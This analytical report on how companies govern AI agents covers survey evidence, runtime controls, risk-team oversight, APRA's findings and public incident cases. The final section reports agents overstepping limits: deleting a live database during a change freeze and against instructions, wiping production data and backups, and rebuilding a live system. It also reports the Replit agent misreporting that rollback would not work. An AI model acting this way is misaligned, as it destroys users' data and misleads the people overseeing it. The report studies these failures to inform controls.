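### The Illumio survey

Illumio's October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets provides the most direct evidence that companies launch AI before its safeguards are ready. Help Net Security reported the results, and Lagonsin (2026) added more figures in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*.

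| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Agree they deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Let AI make decisions or take actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
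| Believe agents need fundamentally different controls from traditional software | 82% |
| Say limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat | 69% |
| Name explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls | 25% |

The 62% figure is about whether safeguards came before or after launch. It covers AI tools in general, and "the right safeguards" could include staff training as well as runtime controls. A company that agreed may have had some controls at launch or added them since.

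The 70% figure shows authority moving from people to software, which can happen with or without a control. If the insurer replaced a claims handler's approval with a $500 limit in a policy engine, it would count toward the 70% even though its control would be stronger than before.

At least 35% of respondents (84 minus 49) claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Both answers can be true, since the insurer might know that its agent opens the claims database but have no record of why the agent made each payment.

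Explicitly defined permissions came last among the main controls, but respondents who didn't choose them were not necessarily relying on instructions alone. Containment outside the AI is also a runtime control, and it ranked near the top with guardrails inside the AI and human oversight. The survey format also limited each option's share. Each respondent named two controls, so the shares add up to at most 200%. If the lowest share was 25%, there were at most eight options, and with six options an even split would give each about 33%.

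The 76% figure for issues or warning signs includes recommendations as well as actions, so it is not a rate of harmful actions. The most common item, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. Among the actions, 26% reported that an agent or tool had connected to a system without security approval, 24% that AI had accessed data it should not have, and 24% that it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

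Among respondents, 29% would let AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% would let it grant or revoke access on its own. According to Lagonsin, 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Of those, 47% permitted autonomous actions in live systems, or about 26% of the whole sample. These companies may be deliberately choosing to launch without a full set of controls.

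Illumio sells software that limits which systems on a network can reach one another, so its advice to reduce what AI can reach describes its own product. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which may have raised the 62%, 69% and 82% figures. But only 27% said the most advanced AI had made network segmentation, Illumio's speciality, more important, and Illumio published that result even though it does little to help sell its product.

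### Rules that are hard to write in advance

Companies rarely explain why an agent went live without controls, so most of the evidence comes from vendors and researchers describing the obstacles companies face. Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, told Help Net Security that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He said companies therefore plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, but rarely do.

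Oswal and Cadeddu give a technical reason. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code and list every call it might make. An agent's model chooses the calls and their contents while it works, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Their system blocks any kind of action it doesn't recognise and records the action's name. An operator then decides whether to define it. The list of permitted actions grows with use, but each unforeseen action fails until someone adds it.

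The people who write the rules also face this difficulty. Salerno and colleagues report that in Yan's experiment on supervising agents, participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them. Those decisions then had to be made when the agent was about to act. Their rules also blocked less overreach than approving actions one by one or having a model review the actions.

A few plain rules may be enough for a narrow task. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent for small companies that could cite privacy law unprompted and refused a manager's request six times, yet sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people when no rule forbade it. With four simple controls, including a check before each action, this exposure disappeared in every run, and the agent cost about half as much to operate. The experiment tested a method proposed in the same paper, so other researchers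 should repeat it before companies count on the savings.

Nandakumara advises writing down the three or four things an agent needs to do and limiting it to those. The claims agent, which makes four tool calls per claim, would fit this easily. A list that short would be either too vague or too strict for an agent that handles whatever arrives in an employee's inbox.

Companies also fear that a rule will break a workflow people rely on. Wang and colleagues assert that halting a valid workflow often does more harm than missing an occasional violation, but they give no figures. Which error is worse depends on the action. Wrongly holding a spoiled-food payment annoys a customer for a day, but wrongly releasing one can permanently lose $500.

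Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the engine first run new rules without enforcing them and log what it would have blocked, so that problems show up before any workflow breaks. In one week, the insurer could test a rule on the claims agent's 14,000 payments. If the rule flagged 700 and claims handlers found almost all of them valid, the insurer could loosen the rule before enforcing it. Fear of disruption is therefore a good reason to delay enforcement by a few weeks, but a poor one for having no control at all.

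### Systems built for people and calls with no common route

In companies' identity systems, IT creates an account when an employee joins, changes it when they move to another job and closes it when they leave. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent may exist for a single task, so if a person has to register it first, that step will either be skipped or delay the work. A common shortcut, as with coding agents, is to give the agent an employee's login, which hides its actions among the employee's.

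A survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix supports part of this. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 78% already included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, which used to cover only staff. At 95% of companies, an agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the past year, though the figure does not show how many incidents were serious. On average, AI accounted for 28% of incidents and people for the rest. The survey shows that companies have begun to treat agents like employees when something goes wrong, but it did not test whether weak identity systems led any of them to launch agents without a runtime control.

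A gateway can also control only the calls that pass through it, and most companies run agents on more than one platform. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 5% used a single platform, 44% used two or three, and 43% used four or more. Amazon's control covers traffic through Amazon's own gateways. If the insurer ran its claims agent there, it would still need another control for the agents employees built in Google's Workspace Studio and those in Jira.

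Kaptein and colleagues note that a third-party agent service may give its customers logs but no way to intercept an action. The customer can then detect a violation only after it has happened. This limits what the insurer can do with agents it rents and is a reason to ask about interception before signing the contract.

The insurer could also put the check at the payment system instead of at each agent. Every payment must pass through that system, whichever platform it came from, so one control could enforce the $500 limit and the list of paid claims. The control would have no record of which files the agent had read earlier, so it could not enforce a rule about emails and confidential data. This is probably the cheapest place to begin for a company mainly worried about money leaving its accounts.

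### Approval and instructions instead of a control

If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams launch without asking. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) covers AWS's interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. AWS sells the platforms such experiments run on, so it benefits from faster approval.

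Approving every action is also slow. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. Among the 107 practitioners who answered their questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. At that rate, most of the waiting doesn't change what the agent does. The rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests may be harmless.

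*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, also reports that human review, the check people trusted, became harder to sustain as agents produced more. One company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to evaluate each code review.

These delays are a reason not to ask a person every time, but they apply much less to a rule that software evaluates. Kaptein and colleagues expect evaluating a rule to add little to the model's own running time, although they have not measured it. If the insurer's engine decides 99% of payments by rule, a person reviewing the remaining 20 a day at two minutes each would spend 40 minutes a day on them.

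Companies may also believe they already have a control because they have written instructions for the model. In Illumio's survey, guardrails inside the AI, which Help Net Security describes as built-in instructions and constraints, ranked near the top of the main controls. Based on the executmive interviews, AWS advises setting security limits outside the agent because agents can misinterpret rules embedded in them. The ranking doesn't measure how many respondents mistake these guardrails for enforcement, and some may use them alongside stronger controls.

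Good behaviour in testing can lead people to conclude, wrongly, that an agent needs no further restriction. Anyone who watched the agent in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* refuse its manager six times might have made that mistake.

### When launching first is reasonable

A company learns what rules an agent needs partly by watching it work. If mistakes are minor and easy to undo, the company can reasonably launch with a log, ordinary permissions and a person checking the results, and build the full runtime control later. Requiring a finished policy engine for every small experiment would also encourage the unofficial launches that AWS's interviewees described.

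Companies with careful projects already do something like this. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found four companies that gave agents bounded tasks. The agents wrote documentation, analysed proposed code changes, reviewed code or looked for faults in logs. People could audit the results, which had to pass human review, tests or other safeguards before going further.

Analysts and vendors give similar advice. The market research firm IDC (2026) recommends read-only access by default and a policy engine to check high-impact or irreversible actions. AWS suggests starting with human approval and giving the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts projects beforehand by asking whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines which controls apply.

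"Reversible" should mean that the company has undone the action in a test. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 88% of the IT and security leaders in Rubrik's survey could not roll back agents' actions without disrupting systems. Rubrik sells data recovery, and the figure does not separate easy reversals from hard ones. Still, an agent that sorts claims into queues is a much better candidate than one that edits customer records, because a handler can move a misplaced claim back in seconds.

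The value of each action can be misleading as well. The most an agent could lose before anyone notices is

actions per day × largest loss per action × days between reviews

A trial with 40 payments a day, a $50 limit and a daily review risks at most $2,000. The full claims agent, with 2,000 payments a day of up to $500 each and a weekly review, risks up to $7 million, although each payment looks small. The insurer could enforce the trial's ceiling without a policy engine by giving the agent its own bank account and putting $2,000 in it each morning.

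Nandakumara's remark about the day that rarely comes is the best objection to launching first. An expiry date on the trial's access would partly answer it. If the agent's key to the account stops working after 30 days, the claims department has to come back with written rules or let the trial end.

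## Why second-line risk teams have limited sight of agents

The insurer's operational risk team is in the second line, so it does not run the claims agent. It normally knows only what other people and their systems pass on. That information goes through five stages before it reaches the risk committee, the directors who oversee the company's risks, and some of it can be lost at each stage.

### From the claims department to the risk committee

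| Stage | What the second line should receive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry naming the agent, its owner, its purpose and its access | Nobody files an entry, or the entry describes a project and not the agent |
| Risk assessment | A judgement of what could go wrong, with limits to match | The business changes the agent afterwards |
| Logs | Records of each tool call and each decision by a control | The records stay in tools that the risk team cannot open or read |
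| Alerts | Prompt notice of faults, blocked payments and unusual totals | Engineers receive the alert, fix the fault and tell nobody else |
| Reporting | A summary of losses, trends and weak controls | Averages and colour ratings hide the agent |

Suppose the claims department registered its agent as "AI claims project, pilot". The risk team assessed the pilot, which made 40 payments a day of up to $50 each and could lose at most $2,000 a day. The department later raised the limits to 2,000 payments a day of up to $500 each. The agent could now lose $1 million a day, 500 times the amount in the assessment on file, but that assessment still counts as complete.

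One weekend, a fault makes the agent duplicate about 20 claim payments a day. An engineer sees the alert on Monday, corrects the fault and closes the ticket. The insurer requires staff to tell operational risk about any loss above $5,000, but no single payment exceeds $500, so nobody reports the fault and the rules don't require them to. The committee's quarterly report rates AI green and lists no reportable incidents. If a less noticeable fault began the day after that report, the agent could make about 180,000 payments before the next report.

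### How moderate losses add up

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A company has 100 agents and wants to know how many its risk team can follow.

1. Employees have registered 80 of the 100 agents.
2. The risk team has assessed 60% of those 80, which is 48.
3. Half of those 48 produce logs that the risk team can read, which leaves 24.

Each stage loses no more than half of the agents that reach it, but after all the stages the team can follow fewer than a quarter of all agents. Even this figure overstates what the team sees, because it counts every agent whose logs the team can read, whether or not anyone reads them.

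| Improvement | Agents the risk team can follow |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Register all 100 agents | 30 |
| Assess every registered agent | 40 |
| Get readable logs from every assessed agent | 48 |

A perfect inventory would add only six agents if nothing else improved, while readable logs would add 24. Registration still matters because the team cannot calculate what share of all agents it has assessed without knowing about the 20 unregistered agents. It could truthfully tell the committee that it has assessed 60% of registered agents, but the share of all agents is 48%.

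Survey results cannot replace the invented percentages. EMA's 53%, for example, is the share of companies with an automated inventory, not a share of agents. Nobody appears to have measured all three rates at the same company. A count of agents is also a poor measure of exposure. The team may be able to follow most of the money if the claims agent is one of the 24 and most of the others draft emails, but if the claims agent is one of the other 76, up to $1 million a day is out of the team's sight.

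### APRA's review of large financial firms

The best evidence about real companies comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and pension trustees and puts their combined assets at A$9.8 trillion. In late 2025, it examined how selected large firms in these industries used and governed AI. It reported the results on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every firm it regulates (APRA, 2026).

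All the firms APRA examined were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in work such as claims triage, loan processing and fraud detection. Most recognised that existing rules covered AI, but few had set up working governance to apply them. APRA also found weak monitoring of deployed systems and model behaviour, and gaps in how firms managed changes and retired old systems.

These findings deserve more weight than a vendor's poll, because a supervisor can question the answers it receives and does not sell monitoring software. But they cover one country and one heavily regulated sector. APRA does not state how many firms it examined, and it reports results with words like "many" and "few" rather than percentages. Most of the letter is about AI in general and mentions agents only in places. A supervisor that wants firms to improve also has a reason to emphasize weaknesses. On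 the other hand, the largest financial firms have long had formal risk functions, so companies in less regulated industries may well have even less sight of their agents.

The review is now about a year old, but the regulator's later statements give little sign of improvement. In May, APRA (2026) still described AI as outpacing many firms' ability to manage its risks. In November, its chair, John Lonsdale, said two of its three concerns about AI had escalated, according to *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026). Neither statement gives the results of a new review. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA's plan for the coming years includes reviews of AI governance, so more evidence may follow.

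### Forms made for projects and models

Companies often register agents on forms they designed for something else. A project form has fields for a sponsor, a budget and a launch date. The paperwork ends with the project, so giving the claims agent a new tool six months later may not require another form. A model inventory is more technical and lists each model's purpose, data, method and last validation. The claims agent would appear there as one language model from an outside supplier, without any record that it is allowed to send $1 million a day.

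IBM Promontory calls inventories with one model per entry obsolete, because an agent may use several models and a business use may need several agents. It prefers an inventory that links each business use to its agents, models, tools and permissions. The level of scrutiny would depend partly on whether an agent acts alone, whether it can change records as well as read them, and whether it directs other agents.

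APRA noticed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", and a firm that does so would naturally reuse its ordinary IT forms. But APRA itself expects an inventory of AI tools and use cases, so a single entry for "claims automation" could meet that expectation regardless of how many agents it covers. American banks might not list agents as models at all, because US model risk guidance excludes them.

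Some teams know about the forms and skip them. In an EY survey, 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). A respondent could be counted because of a single bypass, so the figure does not show how many systems went unregistered.

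A survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft has the same limitation, since SAS sells software for governing AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 92% had at least one language model outside formal governance and 18% had fully operational AI governance. These figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of respondents must have reported both. More than half of the banks with fully operational governance therefore still had a model outside it. SAS's commercial interest does not explain why banks that consider their governance complete would admit to this.

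### Logs that stay with engineers and security staff

Records of the claims agent's activity are spread over several systems. Engineers keep the gateway's decisions in their monitoring tool, security staff keep the logins in theirs, finance has the payment records, and customer service has the emails. A risk analyst who wants to know how many payments the gateway blocked last month must ask an engineer for an extract. The engineer decides what to include, which weakens the analyst's independence even if the engineer is honest.

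Engineers also collect logs mainly to find technical faults, so a duplicate payment that goes through without an error appears in their tool as a success. And if the tool deletes its records after 30 days while the risk team reviews the agent every quarter, records from about the first two months of the quarter will be gone before the review starts.

Restricting access to the claims agent's logs is reasonable because they may include medical details, and copying them to another team creates a second place from which those details can leak. But the risk team could do much of its work with only the claim number, amount, time, rule and decision.

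Sometimes there is no log to share. APRA found weak limits on employees' use of AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms relied mainly on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked technical restrictions to prevent it. A written policy creates no record when an employee breaks it, but software that blocks the action can log every attempt. The risk team could then see how often people or agents try to do what the policy forbids.

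Even the security and IT staff in Illumio's survey often could not audit every agent action. A risk team that gets its information from such staff will usually have less information about agents' actions than they have.

### Shared credentials

Suppose the claims agent shares an account with a nightly script, and the account makes 2,100 payments one day instead of the usual 2,000. The risk team can see that there were 100 extra payments but not whether the agent or the script made them. It cannot calculate the agent's error rate or check that the agent stayed within its daily ceiling.

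The account an agent uses may also pass every access review, because these reviews typically confirm that an account has an owner who still needs it, and this one does. If the agent uses a claims handler's login, the reviewer sees a current employee's name and has no reason to ask whether software is using the login.

APRA found that firms' identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to non-human users such as agents. This is one of the few places where its letter mentions agents by name. APRA treats this as an information security problem, but it also means the second line may be unable to tell which agent a log describes, even when the log is complete.

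### Agents inside suppliers' products

If the insurer rented its claims agent from a software company, the risk team might receive a security certificate, a contract and an annual report, none of which would show what the agent did last week. The supplier could also replace the model without telling anyone, and the insurer might notice only when the agent began referring fewer claims to people. IBM Promontory warns that such unannounced changes can alter an agent's behaviour without leaving a clear audit trail.

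APRA found that AI was increasingly built into other software, platforms and developer tools, where firms could not easily see the underlying model, its training data or the supplier's own suppliers. Firms were therefore less able to assess performance, bias, resilience and security for themselves. Contracts often had not kept up with practice, and APRA saw little evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how suppliers handle data.

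The gap can also affect services that a company would not think of as AI. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, gives the example of an outside debt collector that sends customers AI-generated messages. She asks whether the collector has to tell the bank when it changes a message or receives complaints. If the contract does not require this, the bank's risk team may first hear of a problem from a customer.

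In a September 2026 survey of 261 compliance professionals, 55% said their firm had strengthened its checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier (ACA Group, *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI*). Stronger checks should help the risk team ask for better contracts, but a check before purchase cannot reveal what the supplier changes later.

### Skills and staff

APRA found that many risk and internal audit functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. The shortage was most serious for agents, automated decisions and AI-written code, and assurance work often lagged behind deployment as a result.

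The shortage matters even when the analyst gets the logs. The claims agent makes about 240,000 tool calls a month. Suppose the analyst receives a log of every call and finds that the gateway blocked none. The agent may have stayed within its limits, someone may have switched the rule off, or some payments may be bypassing the gateway. An analyst who understands the system would arrange a test payment of $501 to see whether the gateway blocks it, while one who doesn't will probably accept the claims department's explanation.

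APRA found a similar weakness in boards, which relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. A risk team that cannot assess an agent independently will struggle to correct any errors in what the vendor tells the board.

Evidence on whether companies are hiring to close the gap is mixed. McKinsey's *Global risk productivity survey* describes banks that keep risk staff and budgets steady while their duties grow. In *The 2026 ProSight CRO Outlook Survey*, Devlin and Knox (2025) report that 37% of chief risk officers, mostly at US and Canadian institutions, expected their budgets to grow by more than 5% a year. Extra money may go to fraud or cyber risk rather than agent oversight, and neither source shows how many second-line staff can read an agent's logs.

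### Assurance at a point in time

APRA found that firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it considers poorly suited to models whose behaviour can change. Few had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect a change in behaviour or a failed control. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) explain in *APRA's AI letter*, a commentary from the law firm Clayton Utz, that older methods assume "a stable artefact", which AI does not provide. If the insurer reviews the claims agent every January and the supplier changes its model in February, the review will be out of date for 11 months.

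Small samples can also miss an agent's errors. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are duplicates and a reviewer checks 50 payments at random. The chance that none of them is a duplicate is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Auditors sample because people cannot read every record, but software could search all the payment records for claims that appear twice and find every exact duplicate in seconds.

The second line needs to monitor an agent's actions as well as model drift, which usually means a gradual change in a model's data or accuracy. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 19% of banks monitored drift in real time. Even real-time drift monitoring could miss a duplicate payment, because the claims agent could pay a claim twice while still reading every policy as accurately as before.

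### Responsibility split among functions

APRA lists about ten areas that AI risk can cut across, including cyber security, model risk, privacy, procurement and conduct. It found that firms' approaches to managing change and assurance were often fragmented. For the claims agent, the work might divide like this:

| Function | What it checks | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Whether the model reads policies and claims accurately | A second payment after a correct reading |
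| Information security | Whether the login and connections are secure | Overpayments made with a valid login |
| Privacy | Whether the agent may use medical details | The total amount it pays |
| Supplier risk | The contract and the supplier's reliability | Changes the supplier makes later |
| Operational risk | Losses and failed processes | Losses too small for anyone to report |

Each function could do its work properly and report no concerns, and the duplicate payments would still go unnoticed because no function compares the payment records with what the agent was supposed to do.

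These functions do not always report to the same person. In AlixPartners' *2026 European Chief Risk Officer Survey*, operational risk reported to 95% of chief risk officers, model risk to 60% and compliance to 50%, so at most half could have all three. All the published shares are multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of only about 20 people, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that reporting lines differ.

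*Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey for the governance software company OneTrust in which only 5% of respondents considered coordination and accountability defined across the whole life of an AI system. That standard is demanding, and OneTrust has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells products to those who don't meet it. The more revealing result is that around three-quarters of the same respondents were confident they could carry out individual governance activities. This fits APRA's description of firms that have most of the pieces but do not connect them.

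### What APRA expects of the second line

APRA expects risk management and internal audit to have the technical ability and tools to assess AI systems independently, including work done by agents. Reading the claims department's own assessment would not be enough. APRA also expects firms to:

- assign an owner to each AI system from design to retirement
- assess risks before launch and throughout the system's life
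- monitor continuously, in proportion to how critical the use is
- combine assurance across cyber security, data, model performance, resilience, privacy and conduct
- secure enough transparency and audit rights from suppliers to understand how models behave and change

Boards should receive monitoring reports with defined triggers for action. For the claims agent, a trigger might be a daily payment total above $900,000 or a week in which the gateway blocks nothing.

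APRA's letter does not require the second line to have its own access to agents' logs, or specify how quickly information must reach it. A firm could buy assessment tools, use them once a year and claim to have the required capability, though this would be hard to reconcile with the expectation of continuous monitoring.

APRA proposed no additional requirements when it published the letter, but it warned that it would take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. Nixon and colleagues argue that the letter's expectations are now specific enough for a supervisor to test. Their firm advises companies on such matters and benefits when clients take the letter seriously, but the argument is sound for most of the expectations. An examiner can ask for the inventory, the latest assessment and the name of the person in the risk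 team who understands the agent.

### What risk, compliance and audit staff report

Most polls about agents cover security or technology staff. A few polls have covered second- and third-line staff, but mostly on AI governance in general.

| Survey | Who answered | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| ProSight, August–September 2025 | 142 chief risk officers and equivalents, mainly in the US and Canada | 12% called their AI governance and approvals highly developed |
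| ACA Group and the National Society of Compliance Professionals, September 2026 | 261 members and clients | 51% were confident they could document their oversight at short notice |
| Optro, 2026 | Internal auditors | 28% were confident their teams could audit AI risks effectively |
| Wolters Kluwer, first half of 2026 | 230 US banking professionals | 34% named procedures for stopping a model as their least prepared area |

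ProSight, a financial industry association, ran its survey in 2025, during APRA's review or shortly before it. The share with highly developed governance was 17% at banks with at least $50 billion in assets and 10% at smaller ones. This gives some support to the idea that the large firms APRA reviewed were ahead of others. Devlin and Knox also report that 26% named an immature risk framework as a main obstacle to using AI more widely. The survey's respondents and APRA reached similar views of AI governance in different countries, though "highly developed" is a matter of opinion.

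In the newer and more practical compliance survey, 81% believed their oversight matched the risk of their firms' AI use, but only 51% could document it quickly. At least 30% therefore believed their oversight was adequate but were not confident they could prove it. A compliance officer in that position might be doing good work but keeping poor records, which an auditor would find hard to distinguish from poor oversight. Just under a quarter of the firms were experimenting with agents, so most answers probably concern chatbots and similar tools.

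The auditors' 28% comes from *Focus on the Future* by Optro, which sells software to audit and risk teams. It matches APRA's finding on skills. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) covers another Optro report, in which only a quarter of organisations had comprehensive visibility of how employees use AI. That report combines four surveys from February 2025 to May 2026, and the respondents included security staff. The 58% who thought controls were keeping pace and the 18% with active risk mitigation may therefore come from different groups of people.

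American Banker's headline figure of 72% is misleading. The survey asked bankers in which area they were least prepared, and the figure adds the 34% who chose procedures for stopping a model to the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank can have a stop switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations, so the figure doesn't show how many banks lack one.

None of these published results shows whether the risk team has a list of the company's agents, can open their logs, or hears about an agent's mistakes. Large surveys of auditors often cover other subjects. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *New survey from The IIA and AuditBoard report reveals growing awareness*, for instance, covers 373 audit leaders' views on AI-enabled fraud and their own use of AI. Without direct measurements, the case that second lines have limited sight of agents rests mainly on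 APRA's review and on how companies store and pass on information.

### Whether the second line needs to see every action

Many risk managers would reply, reasonably, that the second line should oversee the system of controls and leave individual actions to others. A risk team that approved the claims agent's payments would be running part of the claims operation and could no longer judge it independently. IBM Promontory similarly wants people to act as governors who set objectives and limits, because agents work too fast for anyone to review every step. Aurelio Maccario, head of risk management at the Italian bank UniCredit, told FT Longitude that once a bank has set the boundaries and rules, "you are ready to run".

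The reply holds only if there is a control system to oversee. In EMA's survey, only 34% of companies authorised agents' actions as they happened. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), which covers 1,754 business and government leaders, found that 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. Only 6% could monitor activity, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents. At a company outside that 6%, the risk team would first have to find out which parts of the control system exist.

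Even good controls let some mistakes through. Among organisations in EY's survey that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with all three capabilities had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY acknowledges that this is a correlation, and the better-equipped group is small, with about 105 organisations at most. But 23% of that group still let at least one incorrect action take effect, so a risk team cannot assume that a control works just because it exists.

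A risk team needs some records of individual actions to check a control. Suppose the gateway normally blocks 20 payments a day, then blocks none for a week. This might look like an improvement in a monthly summary. The risk team can find out whether it is only by checking whether the gateway should have blocked any of the payments it allowed.

Random checks would keep this manageable. IBM Promontory recommends sending a small share of routine decisions to human reviewers even when nothing looks wrong. If reviewers checked 1% of the claims agent's payments, they would examine 20 a day, or 280 over two weeks. They would then have about a 94% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of payments, provided they recognise it. These checks would usually miss much rarer faults, so finding those would require an automatic search of the full records.

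The second line therefore needs to be able to retrieve any action from records that the first line cannot edit, but it does not need to watch every action. The claims department could run the daily checks, while operational risk chooses which payments to examine and repeats a few of the checks itself. In the hypothetical company, this would work for the 24 agents with readable logs. For the other 76, the risk team would have to rely on the business's assurance that the controls work, and for 20 of those it would not know whom to ask.

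## Agent failures in companies and how they were discovered

A few public cases show what an agent could access, which control failed and how long the damage went unnoticed. Surveys can provide incident counts, but they rarely include these details. Four of the five cases below come from ordinary business use, and the fifth is an Anthropic report that mostly concerns tests.

| Case | What the agent could reach | Missing or failed control | How it came to light |
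|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live company database | Nothing outside the model enforced a freeze on changes | The user noticed |
| AWS, December 2025 | A live customer-facing system | No second person had to approve the change | The system was interrupted for 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and its backups | An access token allowed far more than the task needed | The founder noticed within about a day |
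| Amazon, reported August 2026 | Paid use of an AI model | Weak oversight of spending | Nobody noticed for nearly five months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public websites, including a police tip form | Instructions did not rule out submitting forms | A review of old records found it after 72 days |

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still had access to the live database, so the freeze depended on the model following it.

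Lemkin noticed the deletion himself and was posting about it by 18 July. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which described rollback as covering database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. A more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data. After a failure, a company should check its logs and backups before relying on the agent's account.

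Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. It was also improving rollback and building a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because an agent can't delete live data it can't reach. However, Lemkin was running an experiment largely on his own, so the case is weak evidence about companies with an IT department.

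PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, suffered a longer disruption. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the failure to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of a system. It used an access token that also worked on the live system, and deleted the company's production database with a single command.

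An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single command. The cloud provider, Railway, allowed that command to delete the backups too, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

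The details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who published a post the day after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed both the agent and Railway. Crane has an obvious reason to blame his suppliers, but his complaint about the backups does not depend on how the model behaved. Anyone holding that token could have made the same mistake. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and backups that the token could not access would have made it much less serious.

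The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while the best-prepared companies in EMA's survey could contain an agent automatically within minutes. Faster detection would not have helped PocketOS, because only a control that acts before the command runs can prevent harm like this.

### An outage at Amazon's cloud business

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also did not need approval from a second person, as AWS would normally require.

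Amazon disputes this framing and attributes the event to "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon describes the event as extremely limited because it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

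Although the two accounts differ, both describe an engineer with too much access and an agent that used that access. Amazon is right that this could have happened with another tool or by hand. But an engineer who has had excessive permissions for years may never have used them, and may not think of them when handing a task to an agent.

AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. That seems too harsh, because a second reviewer is also a sensible response to human mistakes. The interruption lasted 13 hours, but that figure does not show how quickly AWS noticed it.

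### Spending that nobody noticed

An agent can cause a loss without anything breaking. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed deployment of Claude for coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is an average of about $12,000 a day. Udinmwen attributes the delay to weaknesses in Amazon's oversight of its AI costs.

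This case resembles the insurer's duplicate payments more than the deleted databases do, because the loss grew day by day. Stopping it after a week would have saved most of the money. A daily spending limit is one of the easiest runtime controls to build, because the software only has to add up the charges.

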